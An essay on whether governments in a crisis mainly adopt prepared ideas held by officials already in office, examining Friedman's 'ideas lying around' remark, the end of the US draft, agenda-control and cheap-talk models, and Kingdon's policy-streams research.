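# Do crises adopt the ideas of people already inside government?

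## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

When an emergency forces a government to act quickly, it often adopts measures that an economist, a think tank or a civil servant worked out in calmer years. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this observation when he wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". The narrower insider claim holds that governments adopt prepared ideas in crises mainly when the people who developed those ideas, or their allies, already hold government positions.

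The difference matters to anyone with a proposal and limited time to promote it. If Friedman's version is right, they can write the plan, publish it and keep it current. If the narrower version is right, much of that effort is wasted unless somebody takes a job in a ministry or wins over a person who has one. People working on AI governance now face this choice, as economic reformers did before them.

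### Friedman's sentence

The remark comes from Friedman's preface to the 1982 reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), his case for free markets and limited government. Quotations of it often carry the wrong date. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, dates it to 1962, and Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), an essay by the novelist Cory Doctorow, dates it to 1972. The website Economic Sociology & Political Economy gives the correct year and pages, xiii to xiv. The dates are easy to confuse because the current edition of the book prints separate prefaces from 1962, 1982 and 2002.

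How far to trust the sentence depends partly on its date. It would have been a forecast in 1962, but by the time Friedman wrote it in 1982, the United States had floated the dollar, ended military conscription and elected Ronald Reagan. He was explaining events he had lived through and in part worked for. A rule drawn from a few remembered successes is a hypothesis, and those same successes can't also be used to test it.

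In the preface, Friedman argued that books like his supply material for student arguments and, more basically, keep options open until circumstances force a change. "Only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change", he wrote, and when one comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He called developing alternatives and keeping them available "our basic function", meaning the function of people who write such books. He did not specify who has to hold the idea when the crisis arrives, a professor or an official, or how it reaches a minister. He credited inflation, taxes, the Vietnam War and disappointment with big government programmes, rather than the books, with changing opinion.

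Most objections to the sentence concern its first half. Carolina Journal's *Placing Milton Friedman's famous crisis comment in context* reports the economist Edward Lopez's view that Friedman never meant reform was impossible without a crisis. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the web essay *Having "ideas that are lying around"*, holds nearly the opposite of Friedman's view, that people listen to reason best when things run smoothly and the public is calm. Meltzer's *Choosing Freely*, a review of Friedman's influence by a fellow economist, lists several changes that came without any major crisis, including lower tariffs and the auctioning of long-term Treasury bonds. The insider claim doesn't depend on this dispute, because it takes the crisis as given and concerns whose plan the government then adopts.

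Friedman's readers disagree on that point. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a March 2025 essay about policy work in Washington, interprets him entirely from an outsider's perspective. It argues that congressional staff will meet almost anyone and that executive agencies are only somewhat harder to reach, but that advocates lack an occasion to press their proposals. It advises them to wait for a crisis they have predicted and then point to "a binder of policy proposals". If this is right, a job inside government adds little to what a meeting already provides. Meltzer comes closer to the insider claim. He thought free-market proposals did better in a crisis when officials were already familiar enough with them to believe they could work. But officials can become familiar with a proposal whose author never joins them. Friedman himself "refused to take a job in Washington", according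 to the journalist Binyamin Appelbaum, whom the Hoover Institution quotes.

### Two strengths of the claim

The strong form of the insider claim is that governments adopt a prepared idea in a crisis only if its author or an ally already held a post in government. The weak form is that having such a person in office raises the chance of adoption, so among prepared ideas that address the same crisis, governments adopt a larger share of those with someone inside.

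The strong form is true by definition if an ally is any official who supports a plan when it is signed, because somebody in office has to sign every law and order. The word "already" prevents this by requiring that the ally held the post and supported the plan before the crisis. If an outsider persuades an official in the third week of a banking panic, that case is evidence for the outsider's route.

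### The terms

Here, a crisis is a sudden event or a sharp worsening that pushes officials to decide something outside their ordinary timetable. The failure of the Penn Central railway in 1970 is a small example. After it, according to Meltzer, American regulators lifted the interest-rate ceilings on bank certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more. The political scientist John Kingdon's term "policy window" is broader than "crisis", since an election can open one too. The definition has to leave out what the government did next. Otherwise, because Friedman allowed for crises that are merely "perceived", we might conclude that officials perceived one just because they changed course.

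A prepared idea is a proposal that someone worked out before the crisis in enough detail for a government to act on. One example is floating exchange rates, which Friedman had advocated since the early 1950s, some twenty years before the fixed-rate system collapsed.

An insider is someone who holds a post in a ministry, central bank, agency or leader's office when the crisis begins. Arthur Burns was an insider in August 1971, because he was chairman of the Federal Reserve when President Nixon gathered his advisers at Camp David to decide what to do about the dollar.

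An ally is an office-holder who did not write a proposal but backs it. Martin Anderson, a White House aide from 1969, was an ally of Friedman's proposal to end the draft. Alliance has to be judged separately for each proposal, because the same person may support one of Friedman's ideas and oppose another. Friedman wanted both to end the draft and to float the dollar. *Fifty Years After the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force* (Archuleta, 2020) recounts that in January 1969 Burns urged the president-elect to appoint a commission to plan the end of the draft. But at Camp David, Burns opposed floating the dollar, even after Nixon had tentatively decided on it.

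A proposal is adopted when someone with the authority puts it into force through a law, an order or a formal decision. Campaign promises and commission reports don't count. The proposal to end the draft was adopted on 28 September 1971, when Nixon signed what RAND's *50 Years Without the Draft* (2023) calls the enabling legislation. The Pentagon announced in January 1973 that it had stopped using the draft, but that date marks implementation.

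### Sorting a case

With these terms, three questions are enough to place any historical case.

1. Was a text ready when the crisis broke?
2. Was its author or an ally inside government before the crisis, appointed during it, or outside throughout?
3. Did the government adopt the text whole, in part, or not at all?

Meltzer sorted Friedman's proposals much as the third question requires. The proposal to float the dollar was adopted without major change. The negative income tax, a payment from the tax office to everyone below a certain income, was adopted only in part. Friedman wanted it to replace all welfare programmes, whereas the American earned income tax credit supplements them and excludes people with no earnings. The proposal to abolish the licensing of doctors was not adopted.

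The second question needs a separate category for crisis appointees, people whom a government brings in because of the crisis and who bring a proposal from outside. Some of the economists who drafted El Ladrillo, a Chilean group's programme written before the coup of 1973, entered government this way. Crisis appointees are in government when it adopts their plan, but they were not there before the crisis. Counting these cases as support for the insider claim would make the practical advice less clear, because someone who can expect to be appointed when a crisis comes does not need to spend the preceding decade in a ministry.

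The end of the American draft shows how the sorting works and where it becomes difficult. In 1962 Friedman put peacetime conscription eleventh on a list of fourteen government activities he thought unjustified. Few people cared. The armed forces drafted only 76,000 men that year, and Congress renewed the draft in 1963 with scarcely an objection, according to Singleton's *Slaves or Mercenaries* (2014). The escalation in Vietnam in 1965 changed that. In March 1967 Anderson, then a professor at Columbia University, was advising Nixon, who was preparing to run for president and had long supported universal military training. By his wife's account in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Ending the Draft* (2012), Anderson had just read an article by Friedman when the group advising Nixon began to discuss the draft, and he offered to write a paper on ending it. A fuller version of the paper reached Nixon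 in July. Nixon sent about thirty copies to military and political friends for comment, and in November he told a reporter that he favoured an all-volunteer force. After the election Anderson joined the White House staff and Friedman joined the commission that Nixon appointed on the question. In February 1970 the commission recommended ending conscription.

The text was only partly ready. The principle dated from 1962, and economists in a Pentagon study that began in 1964 had put the budget cost of a volunteer force at about $5.5 billion a year, but Anderson wrote his paper two years into the escalation. The government adopted the proposal more or less whole. Anderson entered government during the crisis, so the case belongs under "appointed during". He is only loosely a crisis appointee, though, because he came in with a new president and Nixon did not hire him to deal with the draft.

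The order of events fits the insider claim poorly. Nixon announced his position in November 1967, when he, Anderson and Friedman were all private citizens, so Anderson's later post cannot have caused that decision. The post may still have mattered for carrying the decision out, because the Pentagon resisted. It is also unclear how much the commission mattered. Anderson recalled that the White House picked five members who favoured a volunteer force, five who opposed it and five who were undecided. But the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, describes the commission's true mandate as charting a path to a volunteer force. If that description is right, the question was settled before Friedman joined the commission.

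There was also an effort inside government, but it failed. The Pentagon completed its study in 1965, but the Johnson administration kept the conclusions from Congress and the public for a year, and the Defense Department maintained that a volunteer force would cost too much. Ideas were also only part of the reason for the change. Bernard Rostker, who later headed the draft agency and moderated the Richard Nixon Foundation's panel, gave five reasons, including Friedman's argument, a population that had outgrown the army's needs, an unpopular war and an army that had lost faith in conscription.

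### What would count against it

One well-documented case of a government in a crisis adopting an outsider's prepared idea would refute the strong form, provided neither the author nor any ally held office before the crisis began. The end of conscription comes close to being such a case if the draft crisis began in 1965. A defender could reply that the crisis came to a head only in 1969 or 1970, when Anderson was already in the White House. Whoever sorts the cases should therefore fix the starting date before looking at who was in office. Insiders' plans that governments ignored don't count against the strong form, because having the author or an ally in office could be necessary for adoption without being sufficient.

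The weak form of the claim is false if governments adopt insiders' plans at no higher a rate than outsiders' plans, so a single outsider's success doesn't refute it. Testing it requires counting the plans that nobody adopted as well as those that governments did adopt.

Suppose a historian collects twenty crisis measures that began as prepared ideas and finds that sixteen of them, or 80 per cent, had an author or ally in office before the crisis. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how many rejected plans also had one. The figures below add the rejected plans in two imaginary countries.

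| | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, someone inside | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Country A, nobody inside | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Country B, someone inside | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Country B, nobody inside | 4 | 196 | 2% |

The adopted plans are identical in both countries. In Country A, having someone inside doesn't improve a plan's chances, and insiders account for most adopted plans because they wrote most of the plans. In Country B, a plan with someone inside is ten times as likely to succeed. Someone who studied only famous successes could not tell the two countries apart. The insider claim is true of both countries when qualified by "mainly", but the strong form is false in both because each adopted four plans from outside.

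Real counts are harder to find. Meltzer identified more than twenty-five specific recommendations in *Capitalism and Freedom* and counted four complete successes among Friedman's proposals, which suggests a success rate below one in six. He warned that such judgements are partly subjective. The rate also includes proposals that never met a crisis, which are not evidence of what governments do in one. Meltzer considered three of the four successes important (floating the dollar, ending the draft and removing interest-rate ceilings), and each of these followed a crisis. No important crisis ever affected medical licensing, state universities or several other subjects on which Friedman made no progress. Without the proposals that never met a crisis, his record looks far better, though not perfect. Reports on American schools used the language of crisis, yet his plan for education vouchers won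 only modest support. But this evidence covers only one, unusually prominent man, and there is no matching count for insiders.

Even a complete count would not show whether having a backer inside government causes a plan to be adopted. Leaders tend to appoint people whose views they already share, as Nixon did with Anderson, so the leader's views may explain both the appointment and the plan's success. Gaps in the record can also bias the count toward either insiders or outsiders, because a group looks more successful than it was when its failures are missing. Officials' rejected drafts may sit in closed files, and outsiders' rejected pamphlets are forgotten.

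## Why would people inside government have an advantage when a crisis breaks?

If officials' plans do better in crises, it may simply be because leaders appoint people who already agree with them. The post itself gives an advantage only if it lets officials do things in an emergency that equally able outsiders can't. Six such advantages are plausible: officials see secret information, sit in the meetings, write the drafts, have the leader's trust, know what legal form a decision needs, and run the organisations that carry it out. Economists have modelled drafting, trust and information, and we can use their models to work out when an insider's advantage should be large.

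### Secret information and a seat in the meeting

On the night of a bank run, an academic who knows more about banking than anyone in the treasury may still not know how much cash the banks have left. Outsiders therefore have to plan for a range of situations, while an official can fit a plan to the actual one. Because the information is secret, outsiders also can't check what officials tell the leader.

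This advantage lasts only as long as the information stays secret. The Johnson administration withheld its study of a volunteer force for a year, which was a short time compared with the length of the debate over the draft. In a crisis that lasts a week, withholding a study for that long would preserve the advantage until the crisis was over.

A seat in the meeting matters because many people compete for a leader's limited time. *Communication and Influence*, an economics paper, starts from the fact that communication takes time, so people choose whom to spend it on. It quotes the organisation theorist Herbert Simon, who expected the frequency of communication within an organisation to roughly follow the pattern of authority. If he was right, a leader in an emergency hears mostly from people who already report to them. Outsiders are advised to wait for a crisis and then produce a binder of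 proposals, but this works only if somebody has time to open it that week. Someone in the room can also answer a colleague's objection when it is raised. But people in the room can still lose the argument, as Arthur Burns did at Camp David.

### Who writes the draft

The standard model of drafting control comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). It is based on American towns where officials propose a school budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law, which may be zero. Officials who want a large budget therefore propose the largest one that a majority still prefers to the fall-back.

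The same reasoning applies to a leader who has only one draft to consider. Suppose policies, such as the size of a bank rescue, fall on a scale from 0 to 100. The leader prefers m = 50 and dislikes departures in either direction equally. If the leader signs nothing, the outcome is q. When q is below m, the leader will accept any proposal between q and 2m − q, because none of these is further from m than q is. A drafter who wants 90 will propose 2m − q, or 90 if that is lower.

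| Outcome if the leader signs nothing (q) | Drafts the leader would accept | Result when the only drafter wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 (no change) |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 25 | 25 to 75 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |

In ordinary times, with q at 40, the drafter gets 60. If a crisis pushes q down to 10, the drafter gets 90, although neither person has changed their mind about the best policy. The leader ends up 40 points from their ideal, as far away as if they had done nothing, so the drafter gets the whole benefit of acting. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". The first row shows that a crisis doesn't help every drafter. If government is already doing more than the leader wants, a drafter who wants it to do more still has nothing to offer.

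The result changes if a second office, which wants 30, can also put a text on the leader's desk. With q at 10, the leader prefers 30 to 90, because 30 is 20 points from the leader's ideal and 90 is 40 points away. The first drafter can win the leader back with 69, the second can answer with 32, and the bidding continues until both are close to 50. At that point q has no effect on the outcome, so the crisis no longer gives the first drafter any extra power. A rival with similar aims, such as a second agency that also favours a large rescue, helps the leader much less. If the second office wants 80, the result is 80, because the first drafter prefers 80 to any proposal that the leader would choose over it.

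Romer and Rosenthal traced the drafter's power to "barriers to entry", meaning whatever prevents other people from proposing alternatives. In a crisis the main barrier is lack of time. An outsider who finished a text years earlier has partly overcome it, which supports Friedman's advice to keep alternatives available, but somebody still has to get that text to the people making the decision. Officials can prepare early too, as members of the Johnson administration did when they drafted a congressional resolution on Southeast Asia before the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. Romer and Rosenthal also suggested that congressional committees swamped by events such as Vietnam or Watergate might scrutinize less closely the budgets of agencies that nobody wanted to close.

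The 1978 article contains no data, and its assumptions may not hold in a real emergency. It proposes a test on Oregon school districts, where the fall-back budget depended on what each district had spent in 1916, but describes that test as still in development. It also assumes a single vote and a drafter who knows exactly what the voters will accept. In practice, a leader can send a draft back, and a drafter who is unsure of the leader's limit has reason to ask for less than 90, since a refusal would leave policy at 10. The leader's ideal point may also move. If a banking panic persuades a finance minister that 80 is the right response, policy will jump no matter who writes the draft, so a large change after a crisis is not in itself evidence that the drafter controlled the outcome.

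The assumption that the law fixes q, the outcome of doing nothing, is the one that fits a crisis worst. In an emergency q is a forecast, and the leader often gets it from the same officials who wrote the draft. If the true q is 40 and the officials convince the leader that it is 10, they can get the leader to sign 90, which is much worse for the leader than doing nothing. How much a drafter can gain therefore depends partly on whether the leader believes the drafter's forecast.

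### Whose advice the leader believes

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a leader can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants something slightly different. In their simplest case, the adviser knows a number, such as the severity of a panic, that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader wants the response to equal the severity, while the adviser wants it to be larger by b, the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted. The adviser can report anything, and the leader can't check whether it's true.

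The leader can't trust exact reports. If the leader took them at face value, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 who saw a severity of 0.40 would report 0.45. The leader would learn to subtract 0.05, and the adviser would then have a reason to add more. A vaguer report can be believable. The adviser names only the range that contains the severity, and the leader chooses the middle of it.

The ranges can't be just any size. Let one run from s to t and the next from t to u. An adviser who sees a severity of exactly t must be equally content with either report, or the boundary would not hold. The adviser's preferred response, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, (s + t)/2 and (t + u)/2. Rearranging gives

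u − t = (t − s) + 4b,

so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, these additions come to 2bN(N − 1) in total, which has to be less than 1 for the ranges to fit. The largest possible N, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Truthful AI Advisors*, is the smallest whole number not below

−1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b).

For a bias of 1/20, the formula gives three ranges, which run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The leader still learns a good deal, since the average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. For a bias of 1/4, the formula gives a single range that covers every possible severity, so the advice carries no information. According to the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the number of ranges falls from three to two at a bias of 1/12 and from two to one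 at 1/4.

Reports from an adviser who is known to favour more action are always least precise about the most severe situations. The adviser can credibly report that a situation is mild, but can't convince the leader that it is catastrophic rather than serious. This is a handicap in a crisis, and it affects a defence ministry that always asks for more forces as much as it affects a campaigner.

In this model, a leader trusts an adviser more when the leader thinks b is smaller. This favours people who share the leader's aims, who are not always officials. A new president may suspect a career official of protecting the department and have more confidence in a friend outside government. Martin Anderson, for example, was such a friend when Nixon took his advice on the draft. Trust therefore gives insiders an advantage only to the extent that leaders appoint people they trust to government posts.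 Trust also matters less when an adviser can point to public evidence, because the leader can then check the claim without relying on the adviser's word.

The formula gives an upper limit on how informative advice can be, since an adviser and a leader can settle into less informative habits. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as preferences diverged, as expected, but the best outcome the theory allows did not account for the results. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. Crawford and Sobel also assumed that the leader knows the adviser's bias. A real leader has to guess it, often from years of working together, and has no such history with an outsider who first appears during the crisis.

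### Formal and real authority

Leaders sign many things they haven't had time to understand. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". It observes that a president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who succeeds picks their own favourite, overruling the subordinate if necessary. One who fails approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

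Suppose that in calm times a minister masters 60 per cent of the issues and a senior official masters 80 per cent. The official's choice prevails when the official has mastered an issue and the minister hasn't, which happens in 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, of cases. If an emergency leaves the minister time to master only 10 per cent, the official's share rises to 72 per cent, though no one has given the official any new powers. Aghion and Tirole derived the effect of urgency separately, using a model in which a superior chooses how long to investigate a proposal before approving it. The superior investigates less when time is short. A superior who expects to agree with the subordinate also investigates less, and might not check at all.

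Subordinates in the model also work harder on a problem when they expect to get their way, because they have less reason to study it if they expect their superior to overrule them. Being inside government may therefore lead officials to prepare more ideas, as well as leading leaders to accept a larger share of them. Real governments would then be a mixture of the imaginary Countries A and B described earlier.

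Approving a proposal without understanding it makes sense only if the proposal is probably better than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole assume this in their main case, but the assumption is doubtful for decisions about war, where a bad plan can be far worse than none. They acknowledged that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find, and their examples come mostly from companies. Real authority also doesn't have to belong to an official. If an epidemiologist at a university understands an outbreak better than anyone in the health ministry, a minister who knows this has reason to follow the epidemiologist's advice.

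### Legal form and carrying the plan out

Before a finance minister can guarantee bank deposits, somebody has to establish whether an existing statute allows it, which body will pay, and whether the legislature has to vote. Government lawyers do this kind of work every week and know which old powers are still in force. Outsiders can hire lawyers and draft a law years ahead, so legal knowledge is probably the easiest part of the insiders' advantage to copy, though copying it is much harder once a crisis has started.

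People inside government control the staff who will carry out the decision, an advantage outsiders can't copy. A leader who must act quickly has good reason to prefer a plan whose author can start work on it immediately. Officials can also obstruct a plan they dislike, as the Pentagon did with the volunteer force. But this control affects which plan a government adopts only when leaders think about how a plan will be carried out before they choose.

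### When the advantage should be largest

If these mechanisms are at work, an insider's advantage should be largest when the government has days rather than months to act, the important facts are secret, and one office writes the only draft. It should grow as doing nothing becomes more harmful, but only where drafts don't compete. It should shrink when the leader knows the subject well. It should be smallest in a slow, public crisis with rival texts in circulation. The argument over the American draft roughly matches that description and fits the prediction, but it is only one case.

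The drafting model also predicts that insiders' plans will go through whole more often in a crisis, even if the number that go through at all hardly changes. The drafter who wants 90 gets a text signed both in ordinary times and in the crisis, but gets 60 in ordinary times and 90 in the crisis. A count of adopted plans would miss this difference.

None of the models requires the author of a plan to be in government. An ally who gives decision-makers an outsider's draft has as much control over the text as an official who wrote one. The models also leave out how taking a government job affects an expert's influence, which may fall.

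Changes of personnel could help to distinguish the effect of trust from that of drafting control. A trusted adviser who resigns can still call the leader, while a successor controls drafting from the first day but has to earn the same trust. If an agency's plans keep succeeding after a new leader has replaced everyone at the top, drafting control is a better explanation than trust.

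## What did Kingdon find about officials and outside specialists?

The models of drafting and advice start with someone who already has a proposal, so they don't explain who develops proposals or whether those people tend to hold government posts. John Kingdon spent four years interviewing people in Washington about how policy takes shape, and his *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is still the usual starting point for research on the subject. He found that politicians and their appointees largely decide which subjects a government takes up, while specialists, many of them outside government, work out the options.

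### The interviews

Kingdon wanted to know why governments give some subjects serious attention and neglect others. According to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study guide to his book, he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health or transport. He also assembled 23 case studies and read government documents, party platforms, press coverage and opinion polls. He probably spoke to fewer than 247 people. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, describes panel interviews with more than 240 participants, but panel researchers interview the same people more than once.

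Kingdon distinguished between the agenda, which is the set of subjects officials are paying serious attention to, and the alternatives, which are the responses they seriously consider. When hospital costs are on the agenda, for example, the alternatives might include a cap on prices and a national insurance scheme. The insider claim is mainly about alternatives, because a crisis has already put the subject on the agenda. It is also about adoption, whereas Kingdon concentrated on what happens before the final decision. His results are therefore better evidence of which plans officials consider than of which ones a government adopts.

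### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

Kingdon adapted Cohen, March and Olsen's 1972 model of how universities and other complex organisations make decisions. They called it the garbage can model because problems, solutions and people accumulate separately and then combine in ways that are hard to predict.

Kingdon describes three streams that run through the federal government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice a problem when a statistic worsens, an existing programme disappoints or a disaster occurs. In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and revise proposals. In the politics stream, elections, changes in public mood and pressure from interest groups alter what politicians are willing to do.

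Proposals can spend years in the policy stream, and most new ones are combinations of familiar parts. To survive, a proposal has to be technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the field and have a cost that politicians might accept. Its supporters give speeches, write papers and hold hearings to get other people used to it, which Kingdon called "softening up". Meltzer made a similar point about officials' familiarity with free-market proposals.

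A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes it possible to join the three streams. Kingdon called the person who joins them a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time, energy, reputation and money into promoting a policy. Under this definition, an entrepreneur need not hold a government post. Windows close quickly because people feel they have dealt with the problem, give up on getting action, or stop thinking about the event that alarmed them. An entrepreneur therefore needs a proposal ready in advance, as Friedman advised, and must also persuade decision-makers that it answers the problem worrying them.

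Kingdon added a chapter to the second edition with three later cases, two of which are relevant to the insider claim. Ronald Reagan's 1981 budget cuts drew on proposals that think tanks had developed for years. The economy was stagnating, inflation was high, and the 1980 election had brought in politicians who wanted to act. Kingdon identified David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, as a key entrepreneur. The case shows the value of controlling the text, because Congress voted yes or no on the entire spending package at once, much as residents do in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets. It doesn't show the value of already being in government, since outsiders had prepared much of the material and Stockman joined the executive branch with the new president.

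In 1993, Bill Clinton backed health care reform and the problem was widely recognised, but specialists had not settled on a proposal. Health care reached the agenda, but without an agreed plan it had difficulty moving towards a decision, even with the president's support.

Kingdon also thought it futile to search for the origin of an idea, because every source has an earlier one. Accounts of his third case, the Tax Reform Act of 1986, credit different sources. SuperSummary credits proposals that Senator Bill Bradley and other entrepreneurs had developed over several years, while Mucciaroni traces the original argument for the reform to tax experts in the Treasury. Mucciaroni rejects Kingdon's view that the search is futile, arguing that historians routinely look for earlier causes without having to trace them back indefinitely.

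We can test whether crises adopt insiders' ideas by asking who wrote the text that was ready when the crisis broke. This is easier to establish than who first had the idea, but it may give officials too much credit. A Treasury draft would count as an insider's plan even if it consisted mostly of parts borrowed from professors.

### Who mattered, and for what

The administration, by which Kingdon meant the president, the president's staff and political appointees, came up as important in 94 per cent of the interviews, more than any other group. Congress ranked nearly as high, but the mass media did so in only 26 per cent. *Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) quotes Kingdon's explanation that "the media report what is going on in government, by and large". It also cites a 1977 study by Walker, who found that the *New York Times* had followed the Senate's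 work on three safety laws rather than prompting it.

Kingdon ranked academics, researchers and consultants fourth, behind the president, Congress and interest groups. His interviewees rated academics as very important in only 15 per cent of interviews, and academics were very important in about four of the 23 case studies. "Very important" is a stricter standard than "important", so the 15 per cent doesn't mean academics mattered less than the media.

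These figures depend partly on how broadly Kingdon defined each group. The administration includes hundreds of people, from the president down, and mentioning any of them counted towards the 94 per cent. Interviewees also mentioned interest groups often, but these groups blocked change more than they promoted it. The kind of influence each group had is therefore more informative than how often people mentioned it.

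| Group | Where they work | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| President, presidential staff, political appointees | Executive | Agenda |
| Members of Congress | Legislature | Agenda and alternatives |
| Career civil servants | Executive | Alternatives and implementation |
| Congressional staff | Legislature | Alternatives |
| Academics, researchers, consultants | Outside government | Alternatives and long-term direction |
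| Interest groups | Outside government | Blocking change |
| Mass media | Outside government | Little, since they mostly report what government is doing |

Kingdon grouped the people who affect the agenda into a visible cluster, which includes the president, prominent members of Congress and the media. He placed academics, career bureaucrats and congressional staff in a hidden cluster of specialists who affect the policy alternatives. These specialists share knowledge of a subject, but they work for different employers, and many have never worked in government.

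This fits poorly with the insider claim. Career civil servants had far less influence on the agenda than political appointees did. If holding a post were what mattered, they should have stood out, since they spend their working lives in the departments concerned. They contributed to the alternatives, but so did professors and consultants. Congressional staff also shaped alternatives, but they work for the legislature and so are not insiders as defined here. Kingdon's results support the claim that governments rely on specialists much more clearly than they support the claim that those specialists need posts.

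Kingdon's results give more support to the claim that it matters who holds senior political posts. He found that turnover among key personnel was one of the strongest causes of change in the agenda, and that elections had much of their effect by replacing the people in authority. But the people who take these posts after an election are newcomers, so their influence, like that of crisis appointees, isn't evidence that crises adopt the ideas of people already inside government.

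A defender of the insider claim could answer that outside specialists succeed through allies in government. A health economist may have spent years discussing a proposal with a department official, who then backs it when the window opens. Kingdon classified people by where they worked, so we can't tell from his categories how often this happened. His findings weaken the claim that a plan's author needs a government job, but not the broader claim that an ally inside is enough.

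### Two policy fields in the 1970s

The study shows that people outside government regularly helped shape the options in two fields of American policy. It can't show whether insiders' plans were more likely to be adopted, because the percentages describe how people in Washington rated various groups and don't track what happened to individual proposals.

The models of drafting and secret information also suggest that an insider's advantage is likely to be small in health and transport, because most of the relevant facts are public, many organisations write proposals, and a reform can take years. A finding that outside specialists mattered in debates about hospital costs is therefore weak evidence about who writes the plan during a bank run. Academics influenced long-term directions more than short-term outcomes, which suggests that their influence may be weakest when a decision is urgent.

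The American system of government probably helped outsiders too. Congress has its own staff, and its committees compete with one another over subjects, so an outsider whom a department turns away can try a committee instead. In a country where ministries draft nearly all legislation, career officials may have much more control over the alternatives. We can't tell from a study of one country how much of the outsiders' influence came from their expertise and how much from the number of places they could take their ideas.

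During the Depression of the 1930s, policy-makers in only some countries considered Keynesian economics, which recommends government spending to revive demand, a plausible response. Drawing on work by Hall and by Skocpol and Weir, Mucciaroni attributes part of the difference to which institutions were responsible for economic policy and whether they gave Keynesian economists access to decision-makers. This comes closer to supporting the insider claim than Kingdon's interviews do, because the governments compared faced a similar crisis, but economists can have access to decision-makers without holding a government post.

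### From the agenda to the decision

Later researchers extended Kingdon's framework to policy adoption, the stage that matters most for the claim about insiders. According to Signé's 2026 review for the Brookings Institution, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Herweg and colleagues split the policy window in two in 2015. In the agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a solution to produce a proposal. In the decision window, entrepreneurs try to get that proposal adopted, and vetoes and each party's seat count become important. Øvald revised this in 2024, arguing that the first window produces only a commitment to act. On that view, much of the bargaining over content happens after the agenda stage.

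The difference between these accounts matters to an outsider. If a finished proposal comes out of the agenda window, someone who helped to write it has had most of their influence before the formal decision-makers take over. If only a commitment comes out, the content still has to be settled, and fewer people take part at that stage. In a model that Michael Howlett and co-authors published in 2015, many people help set the agenda, but only those with formal authority take part in formulation and decision-making. Participation widens again when the government carries the policy out. Outsiders could therefore be influential for years and still be absent when officials settle the text.

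Some entrepreneurs narrow participation on purpose. According to Signé, Johannesson and Qvist (2020) identified three ways of doing this: controlling who takes part, to neutralise opponents; dividing up attention, so that controversial details get less scrutiny; and presenting a reform in small steps, so that decision-makers commit before they see the whole. These tactics work best when arrangements are temporary, the process is exceptional or the entrepreneur has a large say in its design. An emergency committee often meets the first two conditions, and the official who sets it up meets the third. Insiders could plausibly gain an advantage this way in crises, and Kingdon's interviews would not have picked it up.

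A crisis doesn't guarantee a policy window. Birkland found in 1998 that the effect of a disaster or other dramatic event depends on the policy field, including whether organised groups are ready to mobilise over it. Such groups can form outside government, so this finding fits Friedman's advice about preparation but doesn't suggest that insiders have an advantage.

### How well have researchers tested the framework?

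Researchers cite Kingdon's book far more often than they apply its framework. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis searched for English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the book or later chapters on the framework. They found 3,459, but only 334 had abstracts that explicitly presented the article as an application of the framework. Those 334 articles covered sixty-six countries, a far broader range than Kingdon's single case. Their subjects were less varied, with health accounting for 27 per cent and economics for 5 per cent, so most of this work concerns neither financial emergencies nor the economic reforms that Friedman had in mind.

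DeLeo and colleagues cite several critics, including Cairney and Jones, who complain that these applications lack rigour and don't define or measure the main concepts consistently. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn that mistaking a metaphor for a model makes it harder to develop testable theories. The streams are an example, since two researchers can agree that the politics stream was favourable without having measured the same thing.

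Mucciaroni goes further and argues that no evidence could refute the framework as a whole. If a subject is on the agenda, by definition some important decision-makers consider it a problem. A proposal can't receive serious attention unless people with power allow it, so the political conditions must also have been favourable. Every adopted policy will therefore appear to confirm that the streams came together.

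Researchers have responded by writing down shared hypotheses and looking for things they can measure. Signé describes five propositions from Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), with indicators for each stream. The indicators of an entrepreneur's effectiveness are persistence, skill at building coalitions and access to centres of power. Access could be used to test the insider claim if researchers recorded whether it came from a post the entrepreneur already held, an ally in office or a meeting arranged after the crisis began.

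## How was the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution prepared and used?

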